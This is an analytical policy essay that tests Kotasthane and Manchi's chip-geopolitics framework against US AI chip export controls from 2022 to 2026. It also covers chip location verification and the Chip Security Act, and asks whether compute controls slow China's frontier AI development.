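# Abhiram Manchi and Pranay Kotasthane's chip geopolitics and the governance of AI through compute

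## Export controls on AI chips, tested against the book's framework

An export control bans the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or requires the seller to get a licence first. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep the most capable AI chips, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors, away from China. Pranay Kotasthane and Abhiram Manchi, in *When the Chips Are Down* (2023), a book on how states use the semiconductor supply chain as leverage, call this aim denial, which means using siliconcraft (their word for political and economic tools in the field of semiconductors) to cut an adversary off from a technology. They expected denial to have side effects. Firms and allies would struggle with the lost sales, the target would build its own capacity and retaliate, and other countries would start to fear being next. The rules issued since 2022 provide a fair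 amount of evidence for testing these predictions.

### How a chokepoint becomes a rule

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off. To write a chokepoint into law, a regulator has to define which chips the law covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, defines them by performance. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, scores about 15,800.

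Any threshold of this kind gives chipmakers a reason to design chips that fall just below it. The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. BIS dropped the data-speed test a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

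Exporting a chip above the threshold requires a licence, and how much this restricts sales depends heavily on how officials review applications. They approve very few under a presumption of denial, but case-by-case review can allow large sales under the same legal requirement.

Most of these chips never enter the United States, since TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced products in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to chips made abroad with US technology. Nearly every advanced factory relies on American software or machinery, and this chokepoint lets the rule reach nearly every advanced chip. The rule also creates friction with allies. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a broad application of the foreign direct product rule as diplomatically and strategically risky.

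### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The 2022 controls covered China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In 2023 BIS added licence requirements for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because officials worried that chips would reach China through those regions.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) ranked it among the administration's most ambitious economic policies. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. It gave the United States and 18 close allies almost unrestricted access to chips, gave arms-embargoed countries none, and let a large middle group buy chips up to set caps. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but days before then the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce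 the rule because, it said, the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

Policy towards China itself then loosened. In January 2026 BIS moved applications to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In the same month Congress was taking more interest in restricting China's remote access to chips through the cloud, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) complained of mixed signals about what Washington wanted. BIS issued guidance on subsidiaries of Chinese firms in May 2026, and has since described the law as requiring exporters to get a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is.

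That left Chinese companies able to rent the chips they could not import, by using somebody else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, at one site or across linked sites. The control also covers data centres that take on such customers after they already have their chips, but it exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies run.

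The same document requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. It also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Lost sales

Events support Manchi and Kotasthane's account fairly well where firms are concerned. Goswami describes the case of Nvidia's H20 chip in *#158 From Prohibition to Tollgate*, an issue of a newsletter from the Takshashila Institution, the Indian think tank where Kotasthane is deputy director. Washington began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia lost $4.5 billion in one quarter. By July the ban had ended. Nvidia and its rival AMD then agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their China revenue in return for access, and by December the arrangement also covered the H200.

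Lost sales cannot be the whole explanation, however. A government that takes a share of the revenue has its own reason to allow the trade, whether or not Nvidia complains. The H200 decision also came during a trade truce with Beijing. Trump and Xi have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). An administration that wanted less conflict with China might have relaxed the controls even if Nvidia had lost nothing.

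The November 2026 rule instead tightened controls, at a cost to the same companies. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), ties the rule to pressure on the Commerce Department after press claims that it had ignored smuggling. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). So commercial loss did not prevent tighter controls once the political embarrassment was large enough, but it probably affected the terms. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from the five-country licence if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud provider can keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia while its local competitors apply for permission.

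The evidence about allies is weaker than it looks. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from partners and allies as part of the background to the Diffusion Rule's collapse, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which endorsed the rule's security aims, reported substantial concern among partner governments. But those governments mostly objected to limits on what they could buy, while Manchi and Kotasthane's prediction concerned sales that allies would have to give up. The most relevant allies here are Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the machines that chip factories need. Carnegie raised the possibility that both might refuse further restrictions on China, or even roll back existing ones, if Washington also cut their own access to chips. Washington never went that far, so the prediction remains largely untested.

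### Chinese capacity and Chinese retaliation

China is building its own chip industry, but it is hard to say how much of this the export controls caused. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* argues that the controls push China towards a strategy of lower dependence, even with Chinese chips one or two generations behind Nvidia's. Yet China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and included semiconductors in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year, long before the US drafted its October 2022 rule. The controls did not create the policy, but they plausibly gave Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia, a commercial reason to go along with it.

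In January 2026, just as Washington was reopening H200 sales, Chinese authorities reportedly asked the country's technology companies to pause their orders, in order to promote Chinese chips (DIGITIMES, 2026). A day later, the same outlet reported that Beijing was preparing to approve imports, but would limit them because of security concerns. If the controls were the only reason Chinese companies were switching to domestic chips, lifting them should have brought the buyers back, but the Chinese government rationed purchases instead. This could support Kotasthane and Manchi, since a state that has once lost access may not trust its return. It is equally consistent with an industrial policy that would have favoured local suppliers anyway.

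On 9 October 2025 China announced export controls on rare earth products, superhard materials, lithium batteries and graphite anodes, as listed in ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news. China cited national security and non-proliferation, the same terms Washington uses for its chip controls. Ten days earlier the US Commerce Department had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and in November the two governments suspended both measures. The sequence looks like effective retaliation, but it does not show that AI chip controls in particular provoked China's response, because tariffs and the blacklist were part of the same dispute. China also uses such controls in other disputes. In January 2026 DIGITIMES reported alarm in Japan over possible restrictions on rare earths.

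China's draft export controls on AI technology, published in October 2026, fit Manchi and Kotasthane's prediction less well. A state restricts exports of a technology when it has something that others want. The draft could be a response to American controls, but China could just as easily be protecting a lead of its own in some fields.

Kotasthane's more recent writing points in this second direction. *#157 Tech Geopolitics ICYMI*, published in the newsletter Technopolitik in May 2026, describes an accelerating securitisation of technology, meaning its treatment as a matter of national security. One of its five cases is Meta's proposed purchase of the AI company Manus. Beijing has often used its antitrust regulator to stop deals on security grounds under cover of competition law, but Kotasthane notes that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, blocked this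 one. If China now intervenes through its planning agency, it has a set of controls that will probably outlast any particular American rule.

### India and the fear of being next

India is the natural test for the claim about bystanders, because the Diffusion Rule put it in the middle tier while Japan and the United Kingdom were in the top one. On paper the limits were generous. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, set out four routes by which Indian buyers could get chips:

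- A company with national validated end user status, a form of advance approval, could deploy up to 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, rising to a cumulative 320,000 by 2027.
- Ordinary licences could cover another 50,000 for the whole country through 2027, or 100,000 if New Delhi signed an agreement with Washington.
- A single company could import 1,700 a year with no licence at all.
- An older general authorisation, dating from 2007, might also have been available, though its relevance was unclear.

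At the time, the Indian government's AI programme was aiming for 10,000 to 18,000 processors nationwide. The ordinary licences alone would have covered about three times that number.

Carnegie nonetheless expected India to hit its cap quickly and wanted a higher one. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Carnegie was considering a large economy's growth and the country cap of 50,000, whereas the Takshashila researchers compared the caps with current Indian plans and also counted the company route. That route depended on Washington's willingness to use it, and Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that any Indian company would win approval without assurances between the two governments.

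This supports Kotasthane's January 2025 remarks, quoted in The Hindu and collected in the Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in The Hindu*. He thought the caps were no "big deal" and the "bigger story" was India's absence from the group of trusted allies and partners, probably because chips had leaked to Russia. A country's standing matters more than its quota when another government has discretion over its access to chips.

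There are signs that exclusion made India fear tighter controls to come. Takshashila welcomed the repeal on grounds of strategic autonomy and warned that the tiers would have drawn talent and investment towards the favoured countries. It suggested that a minister's talk of Indian-designed AI processors by 2029 could be a response to American attempts at control. The same worry extended to the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location tracking in chips. But India had approved its programme of publicly supported computing in March 2024, ten months before the Diffusion Rule, and many governments want a domestic chip industry for jobs and prestige. Takshashila also concluded that, with the rule gone, New Delhi should reconsider its emphasis on buying processors for sovereign use, advice it would be unlikely to have given if it were sure that India would be the next target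 of controls.

The November 2026 rule makes the fear more reasonable than it was in 2025. Carnegie had warned that controls on one set of countries would only move the smuggling, "perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia, or Latin America", and force further rounds of controls. Eighteen months later the bureau named four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. India is not among them, but the Secretary of Commerce can add any country after consulting one other senior official. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

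The affected governments cooperated in public. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, gives as background that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms, which it denies. Singapore replied to the new rule by defending its reputation and opening talks with US authorities. Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Malaysia was already checking whether imported chips had been re-exported, and Indonesia, where officials had earlier raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary, asked industry about the likely effects. Fear of losing access could explain this behaviour, but so could a wish not to host smugglers. Kotasthane and Manchi's argument implies that in the longer run such countries will look for suppliers that Washington cannot cut off, but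 it is too early to observe whether they will.

### Tinbergen's rule and the Diffusion Rule

Kotasthane also objected to the Diffusion Rule's design. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has policy targets. If a single instrument set at level x moves each target i by aᵢx, then choosing x to hit the first target also determines how far all the others move. With several instruments, y = Ax, where y lists the targets, x lists the instruments and A records the effect of each instrument on each target. The government can reach any combination of four targets only if A has rank four, which requires at least four instruments with independent effects.

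According to Takshashila's account of the argument, Kotasthane held that the Diffusion Rule used a single instrument, export controls, for four targets:

- maintaining US leadership in AI development;
- managing national security risks;
- letting American businesses go on selling around the world;
- achieving foreign policy goals.

An obvious reply is that "export controls" covers several different policies. The rule contained country tiers, caps on quantity, security standards for data centres, and limits on where American cloud companies could put their chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* stresses that it went beyond hardware to cover cloud access and the theft of model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained system has learned. BIS could have changed these parts separately, for instance by demanding better cybersecurity from data centres without lowering the number of chips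 Nvidia was allowed to sell.

So the objection fails if it is only about the number of instruments. But Tinbergen's condition requires the instruments to be independent, and here Kotasthane has a point. Trusted American cloud companies could install no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and no more than 25 percent in the whole tier. Carnegie judged that the 7 percent limit added little to security, given the 25 percent limit and the other safeguards, so it was an additional instrument but not an independent one. The tiers had the opposite defect, because one decision about India's tier settled its market access, security obligations and diplomatic standing. Washington could offer a higher cap through an agreement between governments, but the rule set out no way for a country to move up a tier.

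Carnegie defends the tiers as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American exports and keeping leverage over other governments, so its case does not really depend on the number of instruments. Tinbergen's theorem applies to a government that insists on hitting every target exactly. As the economist Henri Theil later worked out, a government that accepts a bit less of each can manage with fewer instruments. It then makes sense to ask whether another policy would come closer overall. Carnegie judged the alternatives worse. An American monopoly would shut US firms out of foreign markets and antagonise allies. Repeal without a replacement would leave smuggling routes open. Separate bargains with each country would need more officials than Washington has; the Biden administration took months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Carnegie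 therefore wanted to keep the tiers but admit Israel, Poland and the whole EU to the top group, give other countries a way to move up, and cut the licence-free allowance from 1,700 chips to about 300.

This seems to me the wrong place to stop only if one ignores enforcement.

Each instrument needs officials to run it and companies able to comply, which limits how far a government can go in giving every target its own. Sahu and Rao doubted that India had the regulatory capacity even to convert between chip types under the caps, and CNAS urged Washington to fit any revised rule to what it could enforce. By contrast, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends several layers of control (compute thresholds, limits on the use of models, checks on cloud customers) for what is essentially one target, on the grounds that adversaries will get round any single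 point of control.

The November 2026 rule is closer to Tinbergen's prescription than the Diffusion Rule was. It has one control for remote access and another for diversion, an exemption that protects American sales, and a threat of penalties to secure cooperation from foreign governments. Applying it will also take a lot of work. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, and BIS will have to decide those applications case by case.

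## Tracking where AI chips are

When BIS licenses a shipment to a data centre in Malaysia, it relies on the chips staying there. "Tracking" can mean three things, each requiring different data. A government can map the supply chain by finding out which companies carry out each step and which of them have no substitute. It can count AI chips and record who owns them and where they are. Or it can check an individual chip to confirm that it is still in the country its licence allows, or even to learn what its owner is using it for.

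### Maps and counts

Kotasthane and Manchi favour mapping the supply chain so that governments can prepare for supply shocks. Such a map shows companies and processes, and needs no serial numbers. The outline is simple for AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain concentrated in TSMC for fabrication, Nvidia for design, and ASML and a few others for manufacturing equipment. The same map can also show governments where they could cut off another country's supply. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Partner governments would have 150 days to align their own controls, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

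Counting chips is harder, because a chip can sit in one country, belong to a company in another and do work for a customer somewhere else. Trade statistics record only where the equipment went. In its May 2025 article on the repeal of the Diffusion Rule, the Takshashila Institution noted that Malaysia's imports of computing systems and parts had risen sharply while US restrictions were in force. Takshashila could not identify the users from these figures, so it relied on reports that Chinese companies were the main clients of the country's data centres.

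AI chips are easier to track because there are few of them. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Only a handful of developers work on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and they may train a single model on more than 100,000 H100 chips.

A reliable count of a company's chips also gives an upper limit on how much computation it could have used for training in a given time. An H100's score of 15,800 corresponds to about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would take just under 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model to the government. With 8-bit numbers, they would take about half as long. Real training runs take longer because the chips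 don't reach full speed.

A register already exists, but it is far from complete. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, roughly as many as one frontier developer might use for a single model.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from data the server reports about itself and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delays are useful because nobody can make a signal travel faster than light.

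In a basic version of the method, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key that no other chip has, so the landmark can tell which one answered. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres satisfies

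d ≤ 300 × t / 2

A 10 ms round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, since light in optical fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the equipment takes time to respond.

A quick reply proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The landmark therefore has to be fairly close to where the chip should be. This is easy for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, because Sanya, on the southern tip of Hainan, is about 1,900 km away. A reply within 10 ms to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur is enough to rule out the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within roughly 0.9 ms to do the same.

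Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centres on the same road. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. The Chinese companies targeted by the November 2026 rule, for example, rent chips that are where they are supposed to be.

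The chip industry has disputed whether any of this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who worked with Nvidia on the technical questions, told MIT Technology Review that the company's reaction in private was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so Foster's account alone would be weak evidence. But on 30 November, less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

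After that, it is hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible, but how well they work against smugglers is less clear. Nvidia gave no start date, and the requirement does not cover every kind of buyer. The tool also depends on the customer running it. If a chip stops reporting, officials know to ask about it, but not where it went. Nvidia still inspects customers' sites after delivery, which suggests that it does not consider the software sufficient.

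### What chips could report about their use

Location checks are one example of a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into computing equipment that reports on its use or limits it. The name is slightly misleading. O'Gara and colleagues include network cards and switches as well as AI chips, and they think that some mechanisms would need only a software update that draws on security features existing chips already have. Besides location, they describe three kinds:

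- Reports on training and use could state how much computing power a developer used, what data and techniques went into a model, or how often the developer deployed it. Auditors could also test a model without getting access to its weights.
- Checks on cluster configuration could show how many chips have fast connections to one another. Training a frontier model requires a great many, so encrypted links between known components could confirm a cluster's size, or cap it.
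- Offline licensing would make a chip refuse to work unless it held a valid cryptographic licence.

Only location checking has reached commercial use on the scale of Fleet Intelligence. O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers, and much of their work is a research agenda. The mechanisms would have to withstand physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, while protecting trade secrets and working across many chip designs and network layouts. Changes to chips take a long time to reach production, so O'Gara and colleagues want the work done before governments have decided whether they need it.

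### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of checking compulsory. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). By July, senators were planning to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and a third bill on chip sales (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*). Beijing objected at once (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach all three. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

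The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June gives the Commerce Department 210 days to report on which mechanisms are feasible and affordable. Within a year of enactment, the department must require one for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. Commerce could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
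- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks using a landmark server;
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The act could therefore operate without any chip reporting its position, although it is widely described as chip tracking. Commerce may vary the method by region and company, and may choose to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. The act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or new hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States. Commerce can waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

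The bill has become weaker. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, compared the original with the March 2026 version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The deadline for the first mechanisms had moved from 180 days to a year, and stronger ones might not be required until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objected that the audits are only "periodic", whereas nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at very short notice.

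The June version also weakened the reporting requirement, which seems more serious than the deadlines because a location check is of little use if nobody has to report a failure. The March version required Commerce to include in its final rule a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under Huizenga's amendment, the rule only "may include" this duty. The final text of the defence bill, due in December, may differ again.

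### Takshashila's objections

Takshashila opposed the Chip Security Act as soon as it appeared, arguing that tracking would make chips more complex and expensive, expose users to surveillance and worry friendly countries about their strategic autonomy. It also objected that hardware-enabled mechanisms that restrict what a chip can do would limit harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and that determined offenders might get round them.

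The cost objection is somewhat weaker now because Nvidia already supplies a location tool and the June text does not require Commerce to demand physical changes to chips. The objection would apply more strongly to tamper-resistant hardware.

The surveillance risk depends largely on what officials collect. A signed reply to a landmark reveals which chip answered and roughly where it is, but not the model, the data or the customer. Takshashila worried about consumers in particular, but the June text excludes chips that are not made for data centres. The optional register is much more intrusive, because it would give the US government the name of each exported chip's current user. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour developing these mechanisms, warn that careless design could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

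The complaint that controls block harmless uses applies to offline licensing, since a chip without a licence stops working for weather forecasts as well as for weapons. Location checks avoid this problem because they do not restrict what an authorised chip can do. The complaint applies partly to limits on cluster size. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that these limits could restrict high-risk training while leaving smaller projects alone, but a large cluster may also be used for harmless work.

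The objection about autonomy has held up best. Washington would run the register and exempt its own territory from it. American companies could vouch for their own chips, while an Indian company could do so only if Commerce judged it reliable. The act would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but this is limited reassurance because it would not forbid one either, and O'Gara and colleagues explicitly mention deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls.

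Supporters answer that friendly countries would get something in return. The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) raised the prospect of more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partners. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They think governments would need extremely high confidence before lifting existing controls, but that reliable location checks could make controls less likely to spread to more countries.

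Washington has not yet made that trade. In November 2026 it imposed licence requirements on five more countries, the same month Nvidia announced compulsory checks for neoclouds. The defence bill that would include the Chip Security Act would also ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The June text calls only for "any recommendations" from Commerce on relaxing controls for chips that carry security mechanisms. A fair test would be whether BIS lifts the licence requirement for a country such as Malaysia once data centres there have adopted the checks.

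### Open standards and voluntary disclosure

Takshashila itself proposes a multilateral consensus based on open standards and voluntary disclosure, but does not specify what countries would disclose or who would check it. If companies published the number of chips they owned, outsiders could compare the totals with manufacturers' sales and national import figures and catch some false claims. But voluntary disclosure cannot show that a list includes every data centre, and governments most need to know about the ones that are missing.

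Open standards could do more, because a public method for timing a chip's reply would let a server in India or Switzerland serve as the landmark, and nobody would have to take Washington's word for the result. That would answer part of the autonomy objection while keeping the kind of check that Takshashila opposed. O'Gara and colleagues explain that an agreement would need such checks because developers or states that suspect their rivals of breaking the rules have a reason to race ahead. Takshashila's comparison of AI with nuclear technology, which it uses to argue that ideas eventually spread, also supports inspection.

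Rehman suggests that the American register could later help to verify a treaty. It could help verify half of one at most, because it would leave out every chip in the United States. The omission fits the bill's purpose. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, praised it for "denying our adversaries access to computing power", in a statement carried by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). That is denial in Kotasthane and Manchi's sense. Denial requires the United States to watch the chips it sends abroad, while a shared safety agreement would also require it to let other countries check American data centres.

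## Whether control of the supply chain slows the spread of frontier AI

Chip controls slow the spread of frontier AI only if a country that lacks the best chips also gets weaker models, or gets strong ones later. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Frontier AI needs a very large amount of compute, the computing power for training and running models.
2. The governments that hold the chokepoints can keep this compute from the country they target.
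3. That country cannot make substitutes in time.
4. Frontier capabilities do not reach it by other routes.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is good for the first premise, mixed for the second and third, and poor for the fourth.

### DeepSeek and the need for compute

The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to refute the first premise. In December 2024 it reported that training V3, a model at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, had cost $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

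The Takshashila Institution concluded a few months later that hardware alone would not decide the competition. It accepted that AI development still needed more and more compute, but argued that scarcity had led DeepSeek to use its chips better. Kotasthane and Manchi had similarly expected pressure to produce breakthroughs. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) instead treat the same events as evidence of gaps in the controls.

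The $5.6 million covers only 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. It leaves out earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

DeepSeek also got many of its chips legally. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, a version Nvidia made for China with slower data links. US officials had expected such a redesign to take Nvidia years. They did not know that the company could slow a finished A100 by blowing tiny fuses, and the H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December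 2022, but it did not correct the controls until October 2023. RAND argues that a faster correction would have left DeepSeek with H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance.

RAND and CSIS have the better account of how DeepSeek got so far. The weakness of their explanation is that anyone can attribute any Chinese success to a gap in the rules. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, is a fairer test because it came out in April 2026, two and a half years after the correction. Kumar and Sahu (2026) report in *From Chips to LLMs* that V4 runs on Huawei chips, but that DeepSeek probably trained it on a mixture of Huawei chips and H800s. If so, chips from the 2022–23 gap were still useful in 2026, and the controls have taken longer to work than their designers hoped.

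Takshashila also doubted chip controls because it thought the newest models were not a drastic step change from their predecessors. Later results have made this view outdated. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A year later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), measured 79 percent for GPT-5.5.

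Takshashila also expected a shift towards running models, which it thought required less advanced chips than training them. Running models has become more important, but RAND points out that reasoning models perform better with more compute, so the shift increased demand for compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint.

### Legal sales, smuggling and rented chips

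Legal sales alone could have supplied a great deal of compute. In the year when the A800 and H800 were legal, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China, though this includes chips for other purposes. Kumar and Sahu report that after Washington reopened sales of the H200, ten approved Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000. They call this a marginal concession, but it looks larger than that, since the total of 750,000 is more than half the 1.3 million processors that Meta had at the end of 2025.

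But with the Chinese government holding back purchases, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China by 22 April 2026. During those months, Beijing did more than Washington to keep the chip out of China.

Smuggling is harder to measure, since the known figures cover only the cases investigators found. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Assuming a rough server price of $50,000 per chip, that is about 50,000 chips. The allegations against Megaspeed in Singapore involve three times as much money. Smuggling on this scale would not bring China level with the United States, where one xAI data centre, Colossus 2, has about 555,000 Blackwell chips. But 50,000 chips is as many as SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer together.

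Chinese developers' plans give some idea of how much they depend on rented foreign compute. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), the new rule on overseas data centres is partly responsible for delays to GLM-5.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both reports appeared a week after the rule took effect, during the grace period for existing data centres. They show what developers expect to lose, which is weaker evidence than an actual slowdown.

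### Huawei, SMIC and open-source chip design

China's best substitutes are Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which SMIC manufactures. In May 2025 the Takshashila Institution put the Ascend 910B at 280–400 trillion operations a second and Nvidia's Blackwell at 2,250, roughly six to eight times as many. By mid-2026, Kumar and Sahu put Blackwell at about three times the performance of the newer Ascend 950. The two comparisons may use different measures, and Blackwell was about two years old by the time of the second. Still, RAND now seems to have been too confident when it judged in early 2025 that Huawei was falling further behind.

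Quantity is the larger problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SMIC has no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. This works for its 7-nanometre process, but only about 20 percent of the chips from its 5-nanometre process are usable. A factory with an 80 percent yield would get four times as many working chips from the same number of wafers.

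Huawei has also depended on foreign production. RAND notes that TSMC breached the controls by making at least hundreds of thousands of AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei. China stockpiled high-bandwidth memory while Washington spent months preparing a ban. These supplies make Chinese output look more self-sufficient than it was.

Doubling the number of Chinese chips doesn't double the useful work they do. A model as big as V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has to run across many chips at once, and Kumar and Sahu say that chips serving large models can spend up to half their time communicating. Connections between chips are also slower in Chinese clusters than in Nvidia's.

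Kumar and Sahu nonetheless see American leverage eroding. China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025. That figure is a share of the market, so it would rise if imports stopped, even if Huawei did not increase production.

Kotasthane and Manchi put some hope in open-source chip design. In *Semiconductor Geopolitics*, a review of their book, Shree Kumar (2024) describes open technology as a recurring theme. The main example is RISC-V, a free public standard for the basic commands a processor can execute. The RISC-V foundation moved from the United States to Switzerland after members including Huawei and Alibaba worried about American trade restrictions, and Kotasthane and Manchi note that Washington can do little to block access to a public standard.

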